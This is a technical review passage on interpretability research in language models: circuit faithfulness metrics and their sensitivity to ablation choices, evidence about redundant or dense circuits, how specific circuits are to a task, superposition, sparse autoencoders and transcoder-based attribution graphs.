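Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They concluded that its first block reads the formula's clauses and that 34 neurons in the second block test different assignments of true and false to the variables. They compared two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one mispredicted which neurons were active on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the more complex one. But when they put each description's predictions into the network, the simpler one changed the final answer on at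 most 0.3% of formulas, and the more complex one on at most 1.3%. The simpler description would therefore have scored better on a test of outputs alone, even though it predicted the neurons' activity less accurately.

Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the translation functions. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when translating back. Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 25% of answers for the more complex description and 13.5% for the simpler one. The axioms require a complete program with discrete states, and both of the paper's case studies use small networks trained on a single task.

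### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores are easier to get for large models, but they depend heavily on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher has to make, including whether to ablate nodes or edges and what value to replace them with. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

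They then rescored the IOI circuit, whose published score was 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Scores were lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when token positions were ignored than when they were specified. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

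A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. In the IOI data, Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The IOI circuit matches the model on average partly because its overshoots and undershoots cancel.

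Redwood Research argues for resampling, which replaces a part's output with its output on another input. Calling a part irrelevant means claiming that its output carries no useful information about the current input, and resampling removes exactly that information. Replacing the output with zeros or an average also changes its general character, so these methods test a slightly different model.

Miller and colleagues think that the right ablation depends on the question. Mean ablation preserves the model's general tendency to predict names, so it suits a study of how the model chooses between them, while zero ablation suits a search for the parts that produce that tendency. Their clearest evidence comes from the Tracr model that computes proportions, where one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This edge counts as part of the circuit under zero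 ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resampling, which leaves it unchanged. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the team defined "correct" by the same ablation that the methods used.

This is a good reason to report the ablation along with the score, but it doesn't help researchers choose an ablation when they only want to know how a model does something. That choice was still causing problems in late 2026.

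### A circuit with 189 heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes how three models with three to four billion parameters learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain twelve sentences, with "foo" after the pleasant ones and "bar" after the complaints, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to get the rule from the prompt.

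In this account, heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the position of its label. When the model reaches the new sentence, "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches and copy them. Later "copier" heads turn the result into logits. Other heads detect whether any label has occurred more than once, and this signal switches the lookup on. About two dozen "brake" heads make the most recent label a less likely prediction.

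Gao and Gao tested the circuit's faithfulness in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit at the final position. Everything before that position ran as usual. The test therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels. The evidence for how it stores them comes from separate patching experiments.

They measured the margin in nats, as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

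| Heads kept | Replacement for the others | Margin, foo/bar labels | Margin, zorp/quil labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | Resampled | 0.27 (49%) | 0.67 (59%) |
| 79 | Mean | 0.33 (60%) | 0.88 (77%) |
| 189 | Resampled | 1.44 (262%) | 2.40 (211%) |
| 189 | Mean | 1.48 (269%) | 2.76 (242%) |
| Random set | Resampled | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60% of the margin. The other 110 heads came from a later search on prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food".

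The replacement values in the table come from prompts with the same pair of labels, and the result depends heavily on this choice. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text instead, their original set of 67 named heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. They suggest that replacing about a thousand heads with such unusual values put the later layers into a state that had never occurred before.

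In an early version, they mistakenly took the resampled values from the same sentences with the other pair of invented labels. Those values still carried information about the right answer, and the 79-head circuit scored 0.49 nats above the intact model on foo/bar labels. After the correction, it scored 0.28 nats below. Changing the source of the resampled values moved the same heads from about 189% to 49%.

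Gao and Gao acknowledge that their account differs from a sparse circuit in minimality, since no single reader or brake is necessary. Removing any one head worsens performance by at most 0.14 nats. Removing 20 readers together worsens it by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers has no effect. They did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, which could still show that a head matters once others are removed.

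Gao and Gao's explanation is that each head's output is too weak. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. But if weakness were the whole reason, amplifying a few readers should make up for losing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers caused a loss of 0.89 nats on zorp/quil labels, and quadrupling the output of the other three reduced that loss only to 0.46 nats. Multiplying their output by eight made things worse. The 17 must therefore contribute something that the three do not. Gao and Gao do not settle why training spread the work so widely.

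### What a score above 100% means

A circuit that scores above 100% does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. Under the faithfulness formula, this is an error, just as falling short of the model is. On foo/bar labels, the 189-head circuit is less faithful than the 79-head circuit because it misses the model's margin by 0.89 nats, compared with 0.28 for the smaller circuit.

When a circuit scores higher than the full model, it is usually because the circuit leaves out parts that work against the answer. If one part of the model adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 1, the model scores 3. A circuit without the second part scores 4, or 133% of the model's score, which is as far from the model as a circuit that scores 2. Redwood Research warned in 2022 that leaving out such parts can make an incomplete hypothesis appear to explain everything, because the surplus offsets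 whatever else is missing.

This seems to be what happened with the 189 heads. The last 110 include some heads that lower the margin, but others that lower it remain outside the circuit. Gao and Gao found that removing the heads outside the circuit raised the margin on foo/bar labels by 0.40 nats in layers 20 to 27 and by 0.35 nats in layers 28 to 35. They call the circuit complete in these layers because removing the remaining heads no longer does any harm. Wang and colleagues define completeness more strictly, counting a deviation in either direction.

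The missing brakes may matter for the behaviour itself. When Gao and Gao removed the 24 brakes they had identified, the average margin nearly tripled, but the model began to favour whichever label it had seen last, so a larger margin does not always mean that the model is choosing better.

Scores can also exceed 100% for reasons unrelated to components that suppress the correct answer. The replacement values may contain information about the answer, as in Gao and Gao's early version, or a few prompts with tiny logit differences may dominate an average of percentages. Resampling can also improve a model's performance by accident. If two parts make errors that reinforce each other, drawing their values from different inputs breaks the link between those errors.

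As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. Against the 189-head circuit, an adversary would probably start by restoring the omitted components that lower the score. This should bring the score down towards 100% and reveal any problems masked by the excess.

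## Whether a task has one circuit of its own

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test may be one of many that would pass it, and other tasks may depend on it just as much. Researchers who speak of "the IOI circuit" usually assume instead that each ability has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism with a privileged place in the network. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. They reject it in favour of the dense account, which holds that the computation is redundant and spread out.

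### Every explanation of a tiny network

The clearest evidence that a task can have more than one circuit comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* trains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on Boolean functions. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

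The team searched for explanations in two ways. First, they listed the network's subgraphs, kept those that matched the full network's answers, and looked for logic gates that the remaining neurons could be computing. They accepted a reading only if running part of the network and then translating the activations into 0s and 1s gave the same result as translating first and then applying the gates. Second, they started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that might implement it. They tested each candidate by giving the neurons values from another input and checking whether the network and the algorithm changed their answers in the same way.

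Both searches found many perfect explanations. Several subgraphs made no errors, and a single subgraph had several consistent interpretations. Two different algorithms fitted the network perfectly, each in more than one place. The team counted two explanations as conflicting only if they had the same goal and simplified the network in the same way but differed in the algorithm or its location, so the conflicts are not just differences in level of detail.

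XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs on which an explanation could fail, but also far more subgraphs to try. The team does not require an explanation to be unique, since one that lets people predict or control a network may be good enough for some purposes, even if a conflicting one would work as well.

### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

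Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. Their search gives each of the 32,491 edges in the graph a trainable score $l_e$, which a sigmoid function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping that edge. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts the scores to minimise

$$\text{fidelity} + a \cdot \text{sparsity} + b \cdot \text{completeness} + c \cdot \text{overlap}$$

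The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weights of the last three terms. The fidelity term rewards a selection of edges (a mask) that can still do the task, and the sparsity term penalises the number of edges. The completeness term rewards masks whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. These three terms come from an earlier method called DiscoGP. Chen and colleagues added the overlap penalty:

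$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $R$ is the set of edges in a circuit that the search has already found, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph. Reusing an old edge costs something, so the search prefers a different route if one works equally well. The edges outside the mask carry zeros. (Chen and colleagues call a subgraph that can do the task under this condition a "sheaf", because many published circuits need realistic values in the pruned edges.)

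For IOI, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289, each less than 4% of the graph. Both scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. The overlap is tiny, but it is about twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of the same sizes would share. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

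The circuits also differ without the penalty. Those from two runs with different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges on IOI and between 20% and 26% on the other benchmarks.

The two IOI circuits differ much less in which nodes they include than in how they connect them. They share 64% of the nodes that appear in either. Each includes about 70% of the graph's nodes, so neither looks much like the list of 26 heads from 2022.

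### Twenty circuits and a chain of three edges

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. The circuits had 929 edges on average and were 99.6% accurate. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The team concluded that the runs do not converge on a common core.

The same numbers support a different reading. Twenty random selections of this size would together have covered about 14,300 edges, and almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all of them. The actual runs kept returning to the same edges despite the penalty, and the set of edges shared by every run stopped shrinking at the sixteenth run. Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 runs is also very strict, since an edge that the search picks 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of doing so.

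Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. The team searched their subsets and found that three edges are enough for 86.7% accuracy. The three form a single chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 (which determines what the head copies), and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is surprising here because in the 2022 circuit it is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The set-up suggests an explanation that Chen and colleagues do not propose. The chain leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head should attend to all positions equally. An IOI sentence contains John twice and Mary once, so a head that suppresses every name equally would lower John's score more and leave Mary with the higher score. In the intact model, the head attends mostly to Mary and lowers Mary's score. If this explanation is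 right, the three edges solve IOI by a method that the model does not normally use.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left it at least 99.8% accurate, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that no component is indispensable. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the names. This is puzzling, because cutting a chain in two places should do little more than cutting it once. It is also hard to explain on a dense account, where losing two of 32,491 edges should hardly matter.

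When the team barred the search from using the three edges, it found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The search succeeded only after the team split the task into sentences where the answer is the first name mentioned and sentences where it is the second. But a circuit can solve either half without checking which name occurs twice, because the answer is always in the same position. Success on the two halves is therefore weak evidence that the model can do IOI without these edges.

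### Why there might be so many circuits

Chen and colleagues propose the distributive dense circuit hypothesis, under which a model contains several faithful circuits for a given task, with little overlap between them. They support it with a theoretical argument that there are more circuits than distinguishable results.

Suppose ten edges add from 1 to 10 points to an answer's score, each a different whole number, and a circuit keeps five of them. There are 252 possible circuits but only 26 possible totals, the whole numbers from 15 to 40, so at least ten circuits must have the same total.

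The general version gives each edge $e$ a vector $s_e$, which lists its effect on every output for every prompt, $D$ numbers in all. It assumes that these effects simply add up. Let $B$ be the largest possible effect of one edge, and let each circuit have $s$ of the $E$ edges. If we round each of the $D$ totals to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of distinguishable results is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

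If the number of circuits, $\binom{E}{s}$, is greater than $K$, two of them must agree to within δ on every output. Shifting each logit by at most δ cannot change the model's answer if that answer's logit exceeds every other by more than 2δ. If the number of circuits exceeds $K$ by enough, a further counting argument shows that two of them agree this closely and also overlap little.

The assumptions that Chen and colleagues call mild are quite demanding. $K$ grows exponentially with the number of outputs and prompts. The proof counts one edge for each head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and at most $2^{156}$ circuits. Even if each prompt had one output with only two distinguishable values, 156 prompts would allow as many results as there are circuits. On a benchmark with hundreds of prompts, the count therefore doesn't guarantee that any circuits agree, although many still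 may. The effects of edges also add up only approximately and only near the intact model, and a circuit that zeroes 96% of the edges is far from it.

A more basic gap is that two circuits can agree with each other while neither matches the full model. In the example, all ten edges total 55, which no set of five can reach. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the circuits stay close to the full model. So the argument makes low-overlap circuits plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

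### Redundancy, backup and routes that a mask creates

The experiments show that many masks work. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the different circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. They contrast this with backup heads, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, which do little until something else breaks. They also cite the hydra effect, in which another head or layer takes over after researchers remove an important one.

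An invented example shows how redundancy and backup differ. Suppose head P always adds 3 to the right answer's logit, and a logit of 3 is enough for the model to answer correctly.

| | Head Q adds, in the intact model | Head Q adds, without P |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 3 | 3 |
| Backup | 0 | 3 |
| Route created by a mask | 0 | 0, unless most of the model is also missing |

In the first two cases, the model still gets the answer right without P, so knocking out P cannot distinguish them. That requires measuring what Q contributes when nothing is knocked out. The last row describes a route that works only because a mask has switched off almost everything else. Layer normalisation makes such routes more likely because it rescales the final vector to a standard size, which magnifies a weak contribution if it is the only one left.

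Chen and colleagues tested each circuit with more than 96% of the edges set to zero. This damages the model far more than knocking out three name movers, so it could easily activate backup routes or create new ones. A mask trained to produce the right name shows that the model's weights can solve the task through the edges it keeps, but not that the intact model solves it that way.

Another of their results makes independent redundancy less likely. If both IOI circuits ran side by side in the intact model, removing the smaller one should leave the larger one able to do the task. The removal leaves about 93% of the larger circuit's edges in place, along with most of the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Perhaps both circuits depend on a few shared edges, such as the three-edge chain, and so are not separate, or perhaps the larger circuit works only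 when the rest of the model is removed. The completeness term also encourages the drop in accuracy, because it rewards masks whose removal breaks the model. Repeating the removal with realistic values instead of zeros, and without that term, would be a fairer test.

Chen and colleagues also compared other search methods, and their results suggest that circuits from different runs share more edges when the search has to stay closer to the normal model. The table gives the number of edges common to all runs on IOI, with percentages calculated from their figures. ACDC is the automated search by Conmy and colleagues, and Edge Pruning trains a mask, as DiscoGP does.

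| Search | Pruned edges carry | Search tries to preserve | Average edges | Edges in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, no overlap penalty | Zeros | The right answer | 987 | 20 (2%) |
| ACDC | Zeros | All output probabilities | 2,195 | 302 (14%) |
| ACDC | Values from another prompt | All output probabilities | 353 | 174 (49%) |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | The right answer | 320 | 35 (11%) |
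| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | All output probabilities | 499 | 226 (45%) |

The comparison is rough, because the methods differ in how much randomness they involve. In the ACDC runs, for instance, only the order in which the search visited a layer's heads varied. Chen and colleagues also object that preserving every output probability may force a search to keep edges unrelated to IOI, which would make the circuits look more stable than they are. Still, even in the two most stable rows, about half of an average circuit is missing from at least one other run, so a single run cannot establish which edges the model uses for a task.

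### Different edges in the same mechanism

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is common. (Niu also co-wrote the paper on low-overlap circuits.) They studied a copying task in which part of a sequence of random words repeats and the model has to continue the repetition. After A B C D … A B C, for example, the right answer is D.

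One study kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. It used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, with three independent samples of each. It extracted 75 circuits by using ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits looked specialised when compared by their edges. In the largest model, overlap averaged 38.5% between circuits from the same band and 36.6% between circuits from different bands. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and the other models showed similar gaps. This might mean that the model copies rare and common words by partly different mechanisms.

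Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing edges do. They took the edges shared by every condition's circuits and added the edges found in only one condition. The added edges helped with words from other bands nearly as much as with words from their own, from 81% as much in the smallest model to 97% in the largest. Specialised edges would have helped mainly with their own band. Without the shared edges, the added edges did not help at all.

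How well the shared core performs depends heavily on how strictly it is defined. In the largest model, edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges common to at least three recovered at least 99% in every model but the smallest. As expected, the core in the largest model also includes all 25 heads that attend in the way typical of induction heads. A mechanism can be stable even when few of its edges appear every time, so the fact that only 11 edges survive 20 runs on IOI doesn't show that the mechanism is unstable.

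The team also replaced the residual vector at the end of one prompt with the vector from a prompt in another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. So the models store the answer in a similar form for rare and common words, though different earlier steps could still produce that form. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different parts, and the team found the difference with the same methods.

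These results do not settle the dispute over IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not try to reduce the overlap between their circuits, and the average overlaps ranged from 37% to 79%, compared with 4% for the two IOI circuits. But the results do show that low overlap is not enough to establish separate mechanisms. The IOI circuits would need similar tests, such as whether one circuit can use intermediate values from the other and still give the right answer.

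The paper also shows that an evaluation can easily hide such differences. Many studies keep *all* the outgoing edges of any part in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. Scoring the shared core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits with the same parts but different edges may then look equally good, because the evaluation restores the missing edges.

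### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit could be stable across runs and still be little help in explaining a particular task if the model needs the same parts for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this in five models with two to four billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about a colour named in the prompt, easy school science questions, and hard ones.

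The team used an attribution method to score every part on each of 1,000 prompts per task. Such methods use quantities like gradients to estimate the effect of patching a part, which is much faster than patching each part in turn. For each prompt, the team listed the top 10% of parts. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear on at least half of the task's lists. *Reuse* is the average share of a prompt's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

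To measure specificity, the team set each circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new prompts per task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that accuracy on task *A* falls when the circuit for task *B* is missing. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task *A* is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing addition's own circuit lowers the score on addition by 60 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 20, the gap is 40 points. The team ran the whole experiment with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

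| Parts | Attribution method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing a random set of parts of the same size and composition, so the parts in these circuits matter, but for nearly every task.

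In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 parts, 14 of which are MLP blocks. One of the other three is a head that attends mainly to the start of the text, whatever the task. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks make up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Zeroing many whole MLP blocks will probably damage performance on any task. The small gap therefore refutes the claim that these circuits are task-specific, but the shared blocks could still contain task-specific mechanisms. The measure also cannot detect specificity when both ablations reduce accuracy to almost zero.

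The team checked whether the parts that two circuits do not share are more specific to their own tasks. Removing these parts usually hurt other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, so they mostly were not. The exception was addition, where the parts found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

The choice of attribution method poses an even bigger problem for the claim that each task has its own circuit. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while those EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The list of parts in a circuit could therefore be better evidence of which method was used than of which task was analysed. If a task has a distinctive circuit of heads and MLP blocks, at least one of these methods is failing to find it.

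The results for neurons were almost the opposite. A task's circuit typically contained fewer than 1% of the model's neurons, yet removing them hurt that task far more than the others. On any given prompt, though, they made up only a small fraction of the neurons with high scores. IOI was again an exception, since zeroing its neuron circuit did not affect accuracy, perhaps because the model relies mainly on attention heads for this task. In Gemma 2 2B, features from a sparse autoencoder behaved much like neurons.

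The team suggests that the lack of specificity may not be a fault in the circuits. Models may build general-purpose machinery and use it for many tasks, which could help them generalise. On this view, showing that a circuit is necessary for IOI does not show that it explains what is distinctive about IOI.

### One task label, several mechanisms

Low reuse of neurons could also mean that the prompts in a task do not all rely on the same mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether the usual procedure for finding circuits would detect this. The team deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset, such as addition and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to recall what is in one of them. They then extracted circuits with 5% of the edges from Llama 3.1 8B. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit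 matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating everything.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits fail on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixed dataset does well on both. It is largely a combination of the two, since 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of them. A circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset is therefore not evidence that the dataset involves only one mechanism.

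The team next created variants of individual tasks, such as IOI with three people or with letters in place of names. They tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models to see whether each variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as the other variant's own circuit. This held in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Of the 21 IOI pairs, it held in both directions for 3, in only one for 14 and in neither for 4.

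When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task, but they are only 5% of all pairs. Some one-way failures were still large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

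Comparing edges would have missed much of this, because the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. As with the copying circuits, testing a circuit on new inputs is more informative than counting shared edges. The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they vary different things. Changing a word's frequency does not change what the model has to do to copy it, whereas adding a third person or lengthening a list may require extra steps. Whether a task has one circuit therefore depends on how broadly one defines the task.

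As a remedy, the team proposes grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly and mostly separated the variants in all seven failing pairs. However, the resulting circuits divided the work clearly in only four of the seven, and circuits from random groups appeared to do so in two. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones.

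### How much of the model a prediction needs

"Dense" can mean that many small circuits are active at once, as Chen and colleagues argue. It can also mean that the model needs a large share of its graph to make a prediction, so any small circuit would leave out something important. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, using ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 passages of Wikipedia text.

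Kervadec and colleagues use a graph with separate edges for each token position, so a 100-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer gives about five million edges. To choose a subgraph, they start at the final state of the last token and keep adding the strongest available edge until the subgraph reaches a set size. An edge's strength is its share of the total magnitude of everything that flows into the same node. They then set all edges outside the subgraph to zero and compare the output probabilities with the full model's.

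About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph reproduced the top 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Reproducing more required roughly ten times as many edges, and each new edge contributed little. So the computation looks sparse when explaining only the top prediction, but much denser when explaining the whole distribution. To be refutable, a dense account would have to state which output it concerns and what share of the graph that output needs.

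This method selects edges by their size in a normal run instead of training a mask to give the right answer, so it is less likely to produce a new solution. It still relies on zero ablation, and a large vector is not necessarily an important one. A better method might find smaller subgraphs, so the figures are upper limits on the size of the subgraph a prediction needs. Even 0.1% of five million edges is about 5,000, far more than a person could easily interpret.

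The smallest adequate subgraphs for different prompts used similar parts, with an overlap of about 0.5 between random pairs of passages. The passages had no task in common beyond predicting the next word, so this overlap fits the finding that circuits for different tasks share many of their parts. In Qwen3 14B, about 80% of the subgraphs' edges were in the early and early-middle layers.

Predictions also needed larger subgraphs when the model was less certain or the most likely token was rare, though the correlation with uncertainty was modest, averaging 0.22 across the ten models. Circuit research mostly uses prompts with one obvious answer and often scores only the choice between two words. A small subgraph is most likely to be enough under those conditions, so the standard benchmarks may make language models look sparser than they are on ordinary text.

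## Which parts a circuit is made of

Circuits for the same six tasks looked barely specific when their nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but quite specific when their nodes were neurons. A claim about a circuit therefore depends on what its nodes are, and a researcher can blame a failed test on the choice of nodes. Most researchers who want parts finer than heads and blocks have trained a second network to find them, because they thought a model's own neurons were too muddled to use. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are good parts after all.

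### Superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons instead of a single one.

Suppose an image model has four neurons and needs to recognise six kinds of object. It can give each object its own pair of neurons:

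| Object in the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later part of the network can detect cats by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with zero. A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a car gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The same rule works for the other five pairs of neurons. But a researcher who looks only at neuron 1 sees it respond to cats, cars and boats.

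The scheme fails when two objects appear together. If an image contains both a cat and a hand, all four neurons switch on, so all six detectors do too. If each object appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, about 0.15% of images contain two or more objects. That rises to 58% if each object appears in 30% of images. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that are rarely active.

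The choice of cats and boats to share a neuron is arbitrary here. The scheme would work just as well with the names in the first column shuffled, so the groupings don't indicate which objects the model treats as similar.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is right, the natural parts of a circuit are the features, and researchers have to recover them from the combined activity of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, keeps only the $K$ largest, and rebuilds $x$ from those:

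$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Some versions penalise active features instead of fixing $K$. Given the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) from the table, an ideal SAE would activate a single feature. A researcher who saw that this feature was active only for cats could label it.

SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, which can make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. The training objective also doesn't account for how the model uses the activations, and SAEs find readable features even in networks with random weights. So a readable feature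 may not be something the model computes with.

A circuit also has to show how features in one layer produce features in a later one, which is awkward with SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of a large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing a path through an MLP block means keeping track of all of them. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to produce the MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block, so that the path from one feature to the next bypasses the neurons.

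### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic used transcoders to draw circuits for individual prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

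$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. The team's largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer, 16 times the number of neurons.

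Ameisen and colleagues substitute the transcoder for every MLP block and call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial predictions. Even so, 50% is low for a stand-in, and the errors can compound from layer to layer.

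The team therefore builds a closer copy for each prompt it studies, the local replacement model. The copy keeps the attention weights and the layer-normalisation factors fixed at their values from the original run. It also adds an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. With these two changes, every activation and logit matches the original exactly. The remaining connections between features are linear, so the direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

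$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. The attribution graph has these effects as its edges. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained, but the result can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

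One graph traces how the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the prompt gives the first letter, N. The model writes "DAG". Three main paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing their first letters in the right place, and then to a feature for writing "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the attention heads attend, which the method cannot show because it holds the attention weights fixed.

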